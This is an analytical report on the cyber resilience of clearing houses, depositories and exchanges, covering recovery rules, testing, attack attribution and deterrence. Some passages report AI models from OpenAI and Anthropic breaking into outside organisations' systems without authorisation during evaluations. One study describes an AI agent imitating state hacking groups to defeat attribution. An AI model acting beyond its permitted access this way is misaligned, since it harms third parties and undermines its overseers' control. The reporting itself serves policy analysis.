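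One possible explanation is that attackers lacked good enough models, since developers restricted the strongest ones. Some attacks may also have gone unnoticed, and a state in particular might save a useful flaw for later. Defenders may also have been installing patches faster than the ESRB feared. Security companies then reported a sharp rise in attacks in October, which weakens the sceptical case, but their figures don't show how many used newly disclosed flaws. The ESRB's claim that attackers are ahead is therefore still mainly a forecast based on what models can do in tests.

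## Resilience rules and how they are tested

Supervisors can require market operators to recover quickly, though they cannot control how good attackers' AI models become. Under international standards, clearing houses, depositories and payment systems should plan to restart within two hours of a disruption. That target suits an equipment failure, but after an attack that corrupts data, an operator that restarts too soon may send false records to all of its members.

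### Two hours, and the end of the day

The two-hour figure is older than the current standards. US regulators adopted it in 2003 as a goal for the main clearing and settlement organisations, after the September 2001 attacks closed offices and cut telephone lines in Lower Manhattan. The regulators mainly worried about losing a building or a whole district, and the remedy was a second site far enough away to survive.

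In 2012 the *Principles for financial market infrastructures* made the aim international. The two committees behind the Principles, one of central banks and one of securities regulators, publish jointly as CPMI-IOSCO. Their *Guidance on cyber resilience for financial market infrastructures* (2016) applied the same aim to cyberattacks. An operator should be able to resume critical operations safely within two hours and complete settlement by the end of the day, even in "extreme but plausible" scenarios.

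The aim is for an operator to be able to restart its system within two hours. Before restarting, it should still judge whether doing so would increase the danger to itself or to others. It should also have a plan in case it cannot meet that aim.

From the start, exchanges objected to a two-hour recovery aim for cyberattacks. In its *WFE Response to the CPMI-IOSCO Consultative Paper* (2016), the World Federation of Exchanges called the aim "inappropriate" in cyber guidance, arguing that a malicious person makes recovery times almost impossible to predict and that the aim belonged only in general rules on operational failures. The committees kept it anyway. Central Banking's *Experts question CPMI-Iosco cyber guidance* then reported industry fears that a rapid restart after an extreme attack would be difficult and even dangerous. Exchanges and CCPs had an interest in avoiding a deadline, but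 the committees have since accepted part of their argument.

In February 2021, a small number of infrastructures had no recovery plans designed to meet the two-hour aim, according to The Full FX's *CPMI Reports Highlights “Serious” Cyber Security Concern in FMIs*. The review it describes covered 37 infrastructures in 29 jurisdictions, and the committees called this finding a serious concern. They anonymised the answers, so outsiders can't tell whether these operators were large or small, or whether they have since adopted such plans.

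CPMI-IOSCO published its *Cyber resilience toolkit* (2026) in September, partly because of the review. The toolkit contains detailed advice on recovery and testing, but it is voluntary, and supervisors are not meant to use it to judge whether an operator complies with the law.

### European, American and British rules

The international standards have no legal force of their own, so governments and supervisors have to turn them into rules.

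| Rules | Main firms covered | Time limit | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: DORA and related rules | CCPs, depositories, exchanges, banks | Two hours for critical functions of CCPs and depositories | Threat-led test at least every three years for selected firms |
| US: Regulation SCI | Exchanges, clearing agencies, quotation processors | Two hours for critical systems, next business day for trading | Annual backup test with chosen members |
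| UK: impact tolerances | CCPs, depositories, payment systems, banks | Each firm sets a limit for each important service | Firms' own scenario tests, plus threat-led tests at some firms |

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025. It does not cover payment systems such as T2, which central banks oversee separately. A firm must report a major incident within four hours of classifying it as major, and no later than 24 hours after discovering it. A fuller report follows within three days and a final one within a month. Authorities can use early reports to see that several firms have the same problem, which no single firm could know.

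DORA also requires each firm to keep a register of its contracts with technology suppliers. If many firms list the same supplier, supervisors can see the shared dependence before that supplier fails. The EU's three financial supervisory authorities used these registers to choose the suppliers they now oversee directly. Their first list, published in November 2025, had 19 suppliers, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

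The authorities can inspect these suppliers and recommend changes. If a supplier refuses to cooperate, they can fine it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay, for up to six months. For a company with an annual turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is about €270,000 a day, or €50 million in total. If a supplier ignores a recommendation, supervisors can, as a last resort, order financial firms to stop using it, though this would be hard to do with a supplier that nobody can replace quickly.

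In the United States, the SEC adopted Regulation SCI (short for systems compliance and integrity) in 2014, the year after the three-hour Nasdaq halt. It covers exchanges, clearing agencies and the processors that publish consolidated quotes. They must immediately tell the SEC about serious incidents. SIFMA (2022), the main American trade association for securities firms, explains that these organizations must also choose members to take part in tests of their backup arrangements.

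In 2023 the SEC proposed extending the rule to the largest brokers and requiring penetration tests, in which hired experts try to break in, every year instead of every three years. It withdrew the proposal in June 2025. The rule didn't cover ICBC's New York brokerage, which would probably have been too small for the proposed extension to cover either.

Under British rules, each firm identifies its important services and sets an impact tolerance for each, which is the most disruption that users or the financial system could bear. For example, a payment operator might decide that every payment must settle by the end of the day. The limit is the same whatever causes the disruption, and the operator may be able to stay within it by using a substitute while its main system is off. According to the Bank of England's *Operational resilience*, payment system operators must also have regard to the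 international Principles.

Britain's rules for securities depositories set a two-hour recovery limit, but they let a depository delay starting its backup if starting it would endanger the integrity of the securities it records. Under a separate regime, in force since January 2025, the Treasury can designate suppliers whose failure could threaten the financial system. The financial regulators can then set standards for those suppliers directly.

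### When a fast restart spreads a false record

In the netting example, A owes B 100, B owes C 90 and C owes A 80. Suppose an intruder changes the CCP's record of C's debt from 80 to 8, and the CCP restarts within two hours without noticing the change.

| Firm | Correct settlement | Settlement with the false record |
|---|---|---|
| A | pays 20 | pays 92 |
| B | receives 10 | receives 10 |
| C | receives 10 | receives 82 |

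The CCP has now taken 72 too much from A and given it to C. Settlement is final, so the CCP can't simply cancel the payments. It has to get 72 back from C, which may have used the money the same afternoon to pay someone else. If the CCP had stayed closed until the next day, A would have paid 20 a day late.

An operator therefore has to weigh the cost of staying closed against the risk of restarting with false records. If, to use invented figures, another day's closure would cost the market $10 million and a restart with false records would cost $200 million, waiting is cheaper if the chance of false records is above 5%. A day's closure of a large system could cost far more than $10 million, but an operator that has just found an intruder would struggle to be 95% sure of its data within two hours.

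CPMI-IOSCO now acknowledges this difficulty, writing that a two-hour restart after an attack "would likely be conditional on the integrity of data". The committees advise operators to prepare for cases where they can't restart that quickly. An operator might complete the day's settlement by means such as manual processing or longer hours, and postpone the full restart to the next business day.

The toolkit also separates the time needed to restart a system from the time needed to check its data. If a restart takes 90 minutes and checking the data takes another six hours, members can't rely on the system for seven and a half hours. An operator could meet a two-hour restart target in its own tests and still need hours more to check its data after an integrity attack.

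### Returning to a clean copy

To recover from altered data, an operator must first find out when the alteration began. It then looks for what the committees call a "golden point", the last state of its data and systems before the intruder arrived. It restores that state, adds the genuine transactions that came later, and compares the result with its members' records before it reopens.

The clean copy must survive the attack. CPMI-IOSCO suggests storing transactions almost as they happen in a place with no automatic connection to the main network. The storage can also prevent anyone, including the operator's own administrators, from changing a record before a set date. This protects the copy from later tampering but doesn't correct records that were already false when they were stored, so staff need to check the copy on an isolated set of computers before they trust it.

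When the damage is limited, an operator may be able to correct the live data instead. If the CCP knows that C's debt is the only false record, it can change the 8 back to 80 and carry on. The committees call this "fixing forward", and they call returning to the clean copy "fixing backward". Fixing forward is faster, but the operator must work for a time with systems it does not fully trust.

Members' records are a useful check because the intruder would have to alter those too. A and C both have 80 in their own books, which is good evidence that the CCP's 8 is wrong. Under the 2016 guidance, operators should reconcile members' positions independently and often, keep a copy of every instruction they receive, and agree in advance on how to get clean data from others. The exchanges replied that members were often the only ones who could reconcile properly. By 2026 the committees were recommending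 standing arrangements for operators and members to reconcile together.

The amount of recovery work depends on how long the false records went unnoticed. If the last clean copy were five days old, operators would have to check or replay almost 1.8 billion transactions at NSCC's usual volume. Most of those trades would already have settled, and the buyers might have sold their shares. Frequent reconciliation shortens the time that false records go unnoticed and makes it more likely that an operator will find them before a restart spreads them.

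If the intruder altered the computers as well as the data, the operator may have to erase everything and rebuild from bare hardware. Doing this by hand is slow because staff have to install and configure each machine, and they may make mistakes. The toolkit recommends keeping a complete description of the servers, networks and databases as code, which can rebuild them automatically. The operator also needs a clean copy of that code, working hardware, and staff who have practised the rebuild.

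Another option is a backup that does the same job with different technology, so that one flaw is less likely to affect both systems. The outages at T2 in 2020 and 2025 showed how a conventional backup can fail to start. But a backup built on different technology has its own weaknesses, and staff have to learn and maintain both systems. The committees warn that the extra complexity may undermine the resilience the backup is meant to provide.

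### Restarting while an attacker may still be there

The committees note that an operator could restart within two hours "to the same vulnerable state in which the attack occurred", and the intruder could then get back in. They therefore advise operators to remove the cause before they reopen, and to investigate and recover in parallel to save time.

A member firm that has suffered an attack faces a similar test before it can reconnect. It has to explain what happened, repair its systems, provide evidence that they are safe and then pass a trial connection. This formalises the caution that BNY showed towards ICBC's brokerage. The committees also want CCPs to have another way for a disconnected member to pay, so that a firm with enough money doesn't default just because it can't send it.

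One question in the toolkit is whether an operator has written rules for waiving outside verification. That verification may be hard to get quickly when security companies are overloaded. A waiver would shorten the outage, but the operator would have to rely on the word of a firm that had just been breached.

These procedures suit a deliberate attack much better than a two-hour target alone does. The committees also advise operators to plan for cyberattacks that accompany disinformation during conflicts between states. But most of the advice depends on human judgement under pressure, and a voluntary toolkit can't ensure that every operator has prepared the people who would use it.

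### Slower repairs, faster attacks and a longer trading week

The ESRB worries that quick repairs conflict with careful testing, and the rules on preventing attacks contain this conflict. In its toolkit, CPMI-IOSCO expects a major upgrade to include a search for new flaws, a penetration test and a trial switch to the backup, but it also acknowledges that attackers with AI may need only hours to find and exploit a flaw.

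Suppose an operator needs five days to test a patch, and attackers need five hours to work out how to use the flaw. The operator is exposed for 115 hours. If automation cuts the testing to one day, the exposure falls to 19 hours. The operator still needs temporary protection during those hours, such as switching off the affected feature.

Operators can also repair the most dangerous flaws first. In the toolkit's example, a flaw with a standard severity score of 7 out of 10 might be rescored as 4 at an operator whose other defences make it hard to reach. This saves effort, but the committees caution that attackers may combine several lesser flaws. AI agents are good at long chains of small steps, so a low score is now less reassuring.

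The committees suggest using AI to scan for flaws and speed up repairs, with people reviewing the results. They warn that such tools can miss real flaws, or raise so many false alarms that staff stop paying attention. Endor Labs found that most of an AI model's repairs failed security checks, which is a good reason to keep the human review.

The time for installing repairs is also shrinking. Graham (2026), in *Equity exchanges prepare for 23/5 trading on Sunday*, reports that five American exchange groups, including NYSE, Nasdaq and Cboe, plan to trade shares 23 hours a day, five days a week, from Sunday 6 December 2026. The table shows the effect on an exchange that previously traded from 4am to 8pm on weekdays and will now close only from 8pm to 9pm each evening.

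| Closed hours per week | Old timetable | New timetable |
|---|---|---|
| Weeknights | 32 | 4 |
| Weekend | 56 | 49 |
| Total | 88 | 53 |

The weekend is still long enough for a large upgrade. Longer trading hours matter more for an urgent weekday patch, which staff could once have installed and tested overnight. They may now have to do it while the market is open, or close the market. Closing a night session should be less disruptive than closing in the afternoon, since far fewer people trade at night, but an exchange may still be reluctant to do it often. NSCC has already given up its weeknight break to support the longer hours.

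Longer hours also require more staff, and a thinly staffed night shift may take longer to diagnose a fault and decide whether to use the backup. An industry survey reported in Traders Magazine's *40% of Firms Aim to Offer Near 23-Hour Trading by Year-End* (2026) found substantial uncertainty about how firms would run the extra sessions. Lyudvig (2026), in *AI-Powered Cyber Threats Raise Stakes for Derivatives Markets*, reports that speakers at a webinar held by FIA, the futures industry's trade association, had already warned that faster attacks and round-the-clock trading create new problems for resilience.

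### Hiring hackers to attack live systems

A threat-led test is the closest thing to a rehearsal for a state attack. A financial firm hires one team to study which attackers might target it, and another to imitate those attackers against the systems the firm uses every day. Only a small group inside the firm knows about the test, so the firm's defenders respond as if the attack were real. The Bank of England has run a programme of such tests since 2014, and DORA now requires them for selected firms in the EU.

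These tests can find weaknesses that a checklist would miss, including slow decisions and alarms that nobody follows up. They are also the part of the rules best suited to an adaptive opponent, because testers can change their plans when they see an opportunity.

Testers have to avoid causing the disruption they are preparing for, so the committees advise banning uncontrolled changes to data and stopping the test if a critical system is at risk. A tester may prove success by leaving a harmless file on an important computer. This shows that an attacker could have reached the computer, but not how long the operator would need to rebuild its records if the attacker had altered them.

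If the testers get stuck, the firm may give them a password or other information so they can try the later stages. This makes sensible use of an expensive test, but a team that reached its target might not have done so without help. A state, however, could have more time than the testers and no obligation to stay within agreed limits.

The toolkit suggests choosing which attacker to imitate by multiplying each one's capability by its intent, both scored from 1 to 5. A state with a capability of 5 and an intent of 1 scores 5, while a criminal gang with 3 and 4 scores 12, so the firm would imitate the gang. This is reasonable if the aim is to prepare for the most likely attack, but a firm that followed only the ranking might never rehearse a rare and severe one. The committees also allow for scenarios that do not come from the ranking.

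A full test can take more than a year, including preparation and follow-up, though the simulated attack itself may last only a few weeks or months. AI models' cyber abilities are improving so fast that a test based on last year's attackers may underestimate this year's. Testers can use AI agents too, but the committees warn that agents without enough restrictions could create new risks on live systems, which attackers would not have to worry about.

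### What the exercises have tested

Industry-wide exercises are easier for outsiders to assess because the organisers publish some results. The largest regular American exercise is SIFMA's annual test of backup connections. SIFMA's *2025 Securities Industry Business Continuity Test* (2026) gives the latest full results. About 100 securities firms and more than 80 market organisations took part on a Saturday in October 2025. They made about 1,100 connections, and about 98% of the test transactions succeeded.

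That is a good result for a network of this size, but it is less impressive for a single firm, because each firm made about 11 connections on average. If failures were independent, the chance that all 11 worked would be 0.98^11, or about 80%, so about one firm in five would have had at least one failure. In practice, failures probably cluster at a few firms. SIFMA also counted a connection as successful if staff fixed a problem during the test, which is fair because they would try to do the same in an emergency.

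The next test took place on 24 October 2026. SIFMA announced two days later that it had succeeded, with more than 90 entities taking part. SIFMA's *Securities Industry Business Continuity Test* (2026) describes the planned test as a four-hour exercise in which firms send dummy orders from their backup sites and receive simulated replies, and as "not a full test of internal systems". Fedwire was not due to take part, and DTCC's companies were due to take part only in a Regulation SCI test on the same day. The Regulation SCI test does not follow a trade through the whole market either, because each operator checks its own backup arrangements with selected members.

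Everyone knew the date and the script in advance, and nobody was trying to interfere. The test therefore shows that firms can reach the market from their backup sites after a fire or a power cut. It provides almost no evidence about false records, because the dummy orders were correct and the exchanges deleted them afterwards.

Other exercises have used attacks as their subject.

| Exercise | Scenario | What participants did |
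|---|---|---|
| Quantum Dawn VI, 2021 | Ransomware at financial firms | Practised crisis decisions and communication |
| Quantum Dawn VII, 2023 | Outage at a critical supplier | Practised crisis decisions and communication |
| G7, April 2024 | Large cyberattack on market infrastructures and other firms | 23 authorities practised coordination |
| ECB, 2018 | Attack that damages data at market infrastructures | Operators and authorities discussed their response |
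| Bank of England, 2022 | Damaged data in retail payments | Firms assessed how they would respond and recover |
| ECB, 2024 | Attack on banks' core databases | 109 banks answered questions, and 28 also ran a recovery test |

SIFMA organises the Quantum Dawn series for financial firms and authorities in many countries. Like the G7 exercise, it mainly tests whether people know whom to call, what to tell the public and who has the authority to close a market. This is useful because a quick and trustworthy announcement could discourage banks from hoarding cash. But participants can agree to "restore the data" in a few seconds, when actually restoring it might take days.

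The Bank of England concluded from its 2022 exercise that some attacks on data might leave firms unable to resume payments by the end of the day, and that trying to do so could do more harm than missing the deadline. It wanted firms to have other ways to reduce the damage while customers waited. A supervisor had now confirmed what the exchanges had argued in 2016.

The ECB's 2024 exercise provides the best practical evidence, because 28 banks had to carry out a recovery rather than just describe one. The ECB found that banks generally had plans but needed to improve them. It did not publish results for each bank. NSCC or FICC would also have to agree on the result of a recovery with more than 150 clearing members, which a bank restoring its own database does not have to do.

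Organisers have good reason to keep the details secret, since publishing too much about an operator's defences could help attackers, as the World Federation of Exchanges argued in 2016. But as a result, the public record contains mostly summaries from trade associations and authorities, which have an interest in maintaining confidence. None of these exercises has produced a public figure for how long a large CCP or depository would need to rebuild altered records and reconcile them with all its members.

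## Finding out who directed an attack

An operator can rebuild its records without knowing who altered them, but a government needs some idea of who was responsible before it can respond. The government may first have to work out whether there was an attack.

### Attack or accident

In November 2026, technology failures disrupted services in the United States on four weekdays in a row, from Thursday 12 November to the following Tuesday. They included one that halted air travel nationwide and a Microsoft outage that affected email. *DNI responds after government's classified internal network went down* (Toropin and Tucker, 2026) reports that a technical problem at JPMorgan Chase on the Monday had wider effects in the financial system. The next day, an internal network that National Security Agency (NSA) staff use for classified messages went down, which the agency blamed on routine maintenance.

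Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, said on the Tuesday that he saw no signs of a cyberattack (ABC News, *National intelligence director says no signs of cyberattack amid tech outage concerns*, 2026). On the Wednesday he ruled out a coordinated or state-sponsored attack (Chiacu, Alper and Stone, *As criticism mounts, Trump administration says tech outages not coordinated*, 2026). Officials told Congress that routine maintenance and patching had caused the failures (DiMolfetta, *Security officials tell Congress tech outages are not malicious*, 2026).

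The government's explanation is plausible, because rushing to patch the flaws that AI has found could cause several outages in one week. But the government was being criticized for its response, so it had a reason to sound reassuring. Coincidences are also more common than they seem. If a newsworthy outage happened on half of all weekdays (an invented figure), chance alone would produce a run of four or more weekdays with outages about eight times a year.

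Frequent accidents make a real attack harder to recognise. An operator that has seen many bad updates may mistake the first hours of an attack for another bad update, and start a repair that leaves the intruder in place. Wrongly suspecting an attack is also harmful, because banks may respond by holding on to their cash.

### Machines, operators and governments

According to *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, attribution usually means asking "who (or what) is responsible?" A full answer identifies the machines the attackers used, the people who operated them, and the state, if any, that directed those people.

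The attacks on American bank websites from 2011 to 2013 came largely from hijacked computers whose owners were not involved. The operators the US Justice Department charged worked for two private companies, so Iran was responsible only if those companies were acting for its government.

*Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) treats whose system acted, who deployed it and who commanded the deployment as separate questions, because answering one does not settle the others. It cites the Tallinn Manual, a guide by legal experts to how international law applies to cyber operations. Under the manual, the fact that an attack came from a government's computers is "usually insufficient evidence" for blaming that government, since someone else may have taken over those computers.

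Uncertainty compounds at each step of tracing an attack. If investigators are 95% sure which machines took part, 80% sure that a certain group ran them, and 70% sure that a state directed that group, they should be only about 53% sure of the whole account.

*Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) describes attribution as a gradual reduction of uncertainty, rather than a case that investigators either solve or fail to solve. They try to establish how an attack worked, then what kind of operation it was, and then who was behind it and why. Certainty tends to fall with each step. Computer records may show how an intruder got in, but they rarely show what a government wanted. US investigators, for example, reportedly disagreed about the aim of the 2010 Nasdaq intrusion.

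Rid and Buchanan note that intelligence from outside the targeted computers, or the political situation, may point to an attack before there is any technical warning. An intercepted conversation between two officials could be better evidence that a state directed the attack than months spent examining damaged machines.

They also argue that how hard a government investigates depends on the political stakes, and above all on the damage. Victims may barely investigate an intrusion that did no obvious harm. An attack that stopped a clearing house would attract the best investigators in several countries, so the chance of identifying the culprit should be better than in the average cybercrime case. But leaders would want stronger proof before making an accusation that might lead to war. Some might prefer to leave the question open if naming a culprit would put them under pressure to retaliate.

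### Instructions, direction or control

The Articles on State Responsibility, written by a UN body of legal experts (International Law Commission, 2001), set out when a state is responsible for someone's conduct. They are not a treaty, but international courts often treat the main ones as binding custom. Under Article 4, a state is responsible for what its own organs do, including its armed forces and intelligence services. Article 8 extends this to private people who are in fact "acting on the instructions of, or under the direction or control of" the state.

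The legal scholar Mačák argues that instructions, direction and control are three separate tests. A government that tells a gang to attack a particular depository meets the instructions test, even if it has no say in how the gang does it.

Control is the most disputed of the three. In the 1980s the United States financed, trained and supplied the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government, and helped them choose targets. In its 1986 Nicaragua judgment, the International Court of Justice held the United States responsible for its own support but not for all the contras' abuses. To establish responsibility for those abuses, Nicaragua would have had to prove that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which they took place.

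In 1999 the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia applied a looser test of "overall control" to an organised armed group. A state meets this test if it pays for the group's military operations and helps to plan and supervise them. The International Law Commission noted that the tribunal was dealing with different legal issues, and the International Court of Justice kept to the stricter test of "effective control" in a 2007 judgment on genocide in Bosnia. A ministry that pays a hacking gang and helps to plan its campaigns, but takes no part in its attack on a clearing house, might be responsible under the tribunal's test but not the court's.

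Article 8 refers to persons and doesn't mention software. The simplest way to apply it to an AI agent is to treat the agent as a tool and look at the people who run it.

### Who answers for an agent

The law is clearest when a state's own staff run the agent. If military officers tell an agent to stop a foreign payment system, the state is responsible under Article 4, even if the agent planned every step without anyone's approval. The difficulty for other governments is showing that the officers ran the agent.

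If a state merely tolerates a criminal group, an attack by the group's AI agent would not be the state's act, because failing to arrest the group's members is not instruction, direction or control. The state might still have broken a separate duty not to knowingly let people use its territory to harm other states, though governments disagree about how far that duty applies to cyberattacks.

A state is responsible for a group's attack if one of its officials told the group to carry it out. It can also become responsible afterwards, under Article 11 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, if it "acknowledges and adopts" the attack as its own. In 1980 the International Court of Justice held Iran responsible for the continued occupation of the US embassy in Tehran, partly because its leaders had endorsed the occupation and decided to prolong it. A minister merely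 congratulating the hackers would probably not be enough to make the state responsible.

Governments know they are harder to blame when outsiders carry out their attacks. *Honing Cyber Attribution* proposes studying when states tend to delegate attacks, and using the results to correct false accusations based on technical evidence. AI agents could make delegation easier to hide. A ministry might give a gang a capable agent and let the gang choose the victims, which would look much like the United States arming the contras. But if the ministry had built the target into the agent, a gang member who only started the program would arguably be carrying out the ministry's instructions.

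An agent may also do things nobody told it to do. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their models had acted against outside organisations' systems without authorisation during evaluations. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company's Systems by Mistake* (2026) reports that OpenAI described its models' intrusion as inadvertent.

If a state's own officers were running such an agent, the state would probably still be responsible. Article 7 covers official conduct "even if it exceeds its authority or contravenes instructions". The commission wrote that rule with disobedient officials in mind, but it would be odd if a state were responsible for an officer who ignored orders and not for a program the officer had started. The rule does not cover purely private acts. In a 1987 case, a tribunal found that an Iran Air agent who had demanded extra money for a confirmed seat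 was acting for himself, not for Iran.

A state's responsibility for a private group's unauthorised act depends partly on whether the act was incidental to the mission or clearly went beyond it. Suppose a ministry hires a gang to copy a depository's records, and the gang's AI agent accidentally stops the depository from working. The outage looks incidental to the mission. If the agent then robbed a crypto exchange, the robbery would seem to go beyond it. However, a state that has effective control of the operation remains responsible even if the group ignores particular instructions.

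A state might plead force majeure, which excuses a breach caused by an irresistible force or an unforeseen event beyond its control. Under Article 23, the plea fails if the state helped to cause the situation or accepted the risk. After the incidents of 2026, a government could hardly claim that an agent exceeding its instructions was unforeseen.

### Borrowed habits

Investigators often recognise a hacking team by its habits, such as its preferred tools, the order of its steps and its working hours. An AI agent can work at any hour and may be able to copy another team's methods.

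In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) told one model, Claude Opus 4.6, to imitate each of five hacking groups linked to Russia, China and North Korea. They ran 20 attacks on two simulated networks with AI defenders. All ten attacks on a company network succeeded, and all ten on a military network failed. In the successful attacks, 55–80% of the techniques the agents used were in the public profile of the group they were imitating.

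Balassone and colleagues conclude that this undermines attribution based on a group's methods. The warning is fair, but "collapse", the word in their title, is too strong. Many groups use the same techniques, so a 55% match may fit several of them. Intelligence agencies also have evidence that is not in public profiles. Alias Robotics, which led the study, sells AI security products.

A pattern typical of one country's hackers is weaker evidence against that country if other attackers can imitate it. Suppose investigators start out thinking there is a 50% chance that country X carried out an attack, and X's hackers leave a certain pattern 90% of the time. If other attackers leave it only 10% of the time, finding the pattern raises the probability that X was responsible to 90%. If AI agents help other attackers leave it 60% of the time, finding it raises the probability to only 60%.

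The language an attacker uses was never strong evidence of who directed the attack. In 2017, analysts at the security company Flashpoint concluded that a Chinese speaker had written ransom notes for WannaCry, a worldwide ransomware outbreak, but the US and British governments later blamed North Korea. AI agents weaken this evidence further because they write fluently in many languages and can add deliberate mistakes.

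Agents may have habits of their own. In eight of the ten successful attacks, the agents made the same unusual move, which was not in any of the five profiles. Such a habit might help investigators identify the model, but many people can use the same model. Greig writes that hackers who breached the CIA in November 2026 allegedly used Artex, a Chinese-made platform that can automate much of an intrusion with any language model. This is weak evidence of Chinese involvement, since people elsewhere can use Chinese software.

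A more serious problem for investigators may be that an operation using agents needs fewer people, which leaves intelligence agencies with fewer to recruit or overhear. In a hypothetical case where each person involved has a 2% chance of giving the plan away by talking, defecting or having a call intercepted, a team of 50 has a 64% chance of exposure, compared with 10% for a team of five.

### What an AI company can see

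The victim of an attack can see what the intruder did on its computers. If the intruder used a commercial AI model, the company that runs the model may know which account gave the instructions, what they were, how the user paid and where the connection came from. This information let Anthropic describe which decisions people made in the espionage campaign it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

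These instructions could be valuable legal evidence. They might show that a person chose the target and wanted an outage, or that the agent caused one while doing something else. *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a paper on civilians who use AI agents in war, suggests that cooperative AI platforms could record how specific a user's goals are. Telling an agent to disable a named bank is more specific than asking it to "weaken the enemy". The paper acknowledges that investigators may not get access to the records and that users may learn to game them.

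An intrusion at the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how much an AI developer can help identify the source of an attack. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July and suspected an autonomous agent, but did not say whose. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible, according to *OpenAI Claims Its AI Models Went Rogue and Hacked Another Company* (Palmer, 2026). A government behind a deliberate attack would presumably not come forward as OpenAI did.

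Developers can also miss evidence in their own records. Anthropic used AI to search 141,000 test transcripts for cases in which its models had entered outside systems, and found three. It later found a fourth case, from January 2026, that the search had missed, and disclosed it in September. It then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no more (Muncaster, 2026, *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*). People could not read that many transcripts, so investigators will probably rely on AI and will need to check its conclusions. Balassone and colleagues cite research in which language models gave inconsistent and overconfident answers about who was behind attacks.

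Even complete account records may not be enough to identify who directed an attack. Spies can steal an account or open one through a front company, so that the records lead to the wrong person. A company in a rival country may refuse to hand over its records. If the records do identify who typed the instructions, they still don't show who gave that person orders.

### Models that leave no account

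A state can keep outside companies from seeing its instructions to an AI agent by running the model on its own computers. It could download an open-weight model, build its own, or steal one. The only detailed records then belong to the attackers, who can delete them. If the attackers rent computers from a cloud company instead, that company may have payment and connection records, but it will not normally have a readable copy of the instructions.

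Private models are less capable, because the freely available ones lag some months behind the best restricted models. A spy might risk exposure to use a better model, because governments rarely go to war over espionage. A government planning to disrupt foreign clearing or settlement would have more to fear from exposure, and would probably accept a slightly weaker model to stay hidden. AI company records are therefore likely to be more useful for identifying criminals and careless spies than for tracing state attacks on financial infrastructure.

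### Two days or four years

The time between an attack and a formal accusation has varied enormously.

| Attack | Formal accusation | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Binance, October 2026 | FBI, October 2026 | 2 days |
| Ukrainian banks, February 2022 | US and UK, February 2022 | 3 days |
| South Korean banks, March 2013 | South Korean government, April 2013 | 3 weeks |
| NotPetya, June 2017 | US and UK, February 2018 | Almost 8 months |
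| Bangladesh Bank, February 2016 | US Justice Department, September 2018 | About 2½ years |
| US bank websites, from December 2011 | US Justice Department, March 2016 | Over 4 years |

Investigators may know much more than these delays suggest. By January 2013, American officials were telling reporters that they believed Iran was behind the attacks on the banks. Criminal charges took three more years, partly because prosecutors have to identify individuals and find evidence they can use in court without exposing secret sources. Politics also affects the timing. Ukraine's security service blamed Russia for NotPetya within days, while Ukraine's allies waited until the following February.

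The FBI was probably able to accuse North Korea quickly over Binance partly because it had long experience with the country's crypto thieves. Investigators might need more time to identify a state with no record of attacking clearing houses.

Victims may know little about an attack at first. For example, on 24 November 2026 the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), which collects banks' reports of suspicious transactions, disclosed that someone had gained unauthorised access to some of its systems. It took some of them offline. Greig reports that the FBI was helping to investigate, that no hackers had claimed responsibility, and that investigators saw no evidence that two of FinCEN's most important databases had been breached.

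Two days later, FinCEN had still not said what the intruders had exposed. It had given firms until 30 December to file reports (Constantin, 2026, *FinCEN hack*). By early December, no official had publicly named a culprit. The earlier Chinese intrusions at the Treasury are a reason to investigate China, but they are not evidence about who carried out this one.

Market operators would have to decide whether to reopen, and banks whether to keep paying one another, before they knew which state, if any, was responsible for an attack. International standards call for operators to complete settlement by the end of the day of a disruption, but even the fastest accusation in the table took two days.

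## Whether states can be deterred

A threat of retaliation is less effective when identifying who was responsible may take days or years. Governments may still hold back for other reasons, some of which apply even if they expect to keep their role secret. In *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (2017), the political scientist Joseph Nye defines deterrence as dissuading someone from an action by making them believe they will lose more than they gain. He describes four ways to do this: punishment, denial, entanglement and norms. Some scholars would count only punishment, or punishment and denial, as deterrence, but Nye thinks the disagreement is mainly about words.

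He also warns against comparing cyberattacks with nuclear war. The United States has aimed to prevent every nuclear attack, whereas most cyberattacks are more like crime, which governments try to reduce but never eliminate. An attack that stopped a large clearing house would fall in between, because even one such attack could do great harm.

### Punishment and denial

Deterrence by punishment means threatening to retaliate after an attack, though not necessarily with another cyberattack. Nye cites escalating responses, from diplomatic protests and sanctions to military and even nuclear force. Since 2011, the United States has reserved the right to use "all necessary means" that international law allows.

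The threat of sanctions seems to have influenced China in 2015. In 2014, the United States had charged five Chinese army officers with stealing American companies' secrets, and China had responded by boycotting a joint committee on cyber issues. American officials then raised the possibility of sanctions. In September 2015, President Xi agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets for commercial advantage, although China had previously refused to distinguish commercial spying from other spying. Nye concludes that the threat changed what China said and perhaps what it did. Sceptics replied that some theft originating in China continued. The case concerned theft by a country with a lot of trade to lose, so it is weak evidence that a similar threat would deter a more isolated country from sabotage.

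The usual objection to relying on punishment is that the victim has to know whom to punish. Nye answers that the attacker is uncertain too, because it can't know how much the victim's intelligence agencies have found out. This uncertainty does less to deter a state that is already under heavy sanctions.

Deterrence by denial means making an attack unlikely to succeed, and it works even if the attacker can't be identified. The ability to recover quickly also helps, because it makes an attack look pointless. Nye suggests that Japan might have judged the attack on Pearl Harbor differently if it had better understood how well the United States could recover. For a clearing house, a clean copy of its records and a well-practised restart may deter attackers in the same way.

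However, a capable intelligence service can get through most defences given enough time. Nye therefore expected denial to work mainly against criminals and small states. Freely available AI models may have weakened that distinction since he wrote. Denial also depends on the attacker knowing the defences are good, and market operators publish little about theirs.

### Entanglement and norms

Entanglement, which means that an attack would also harm the attacker, can restrain even a government that fears no retaliation. In 2009, China's army urged the government to sell some of its dollar holdings to punish the United States for selling arms to Taiwan. The central bank pointed out that this would be very costly for China, and the government sided with it. China would have a similar problem if it disabled American settlement, since it might be unable to sell its own dollar securities.

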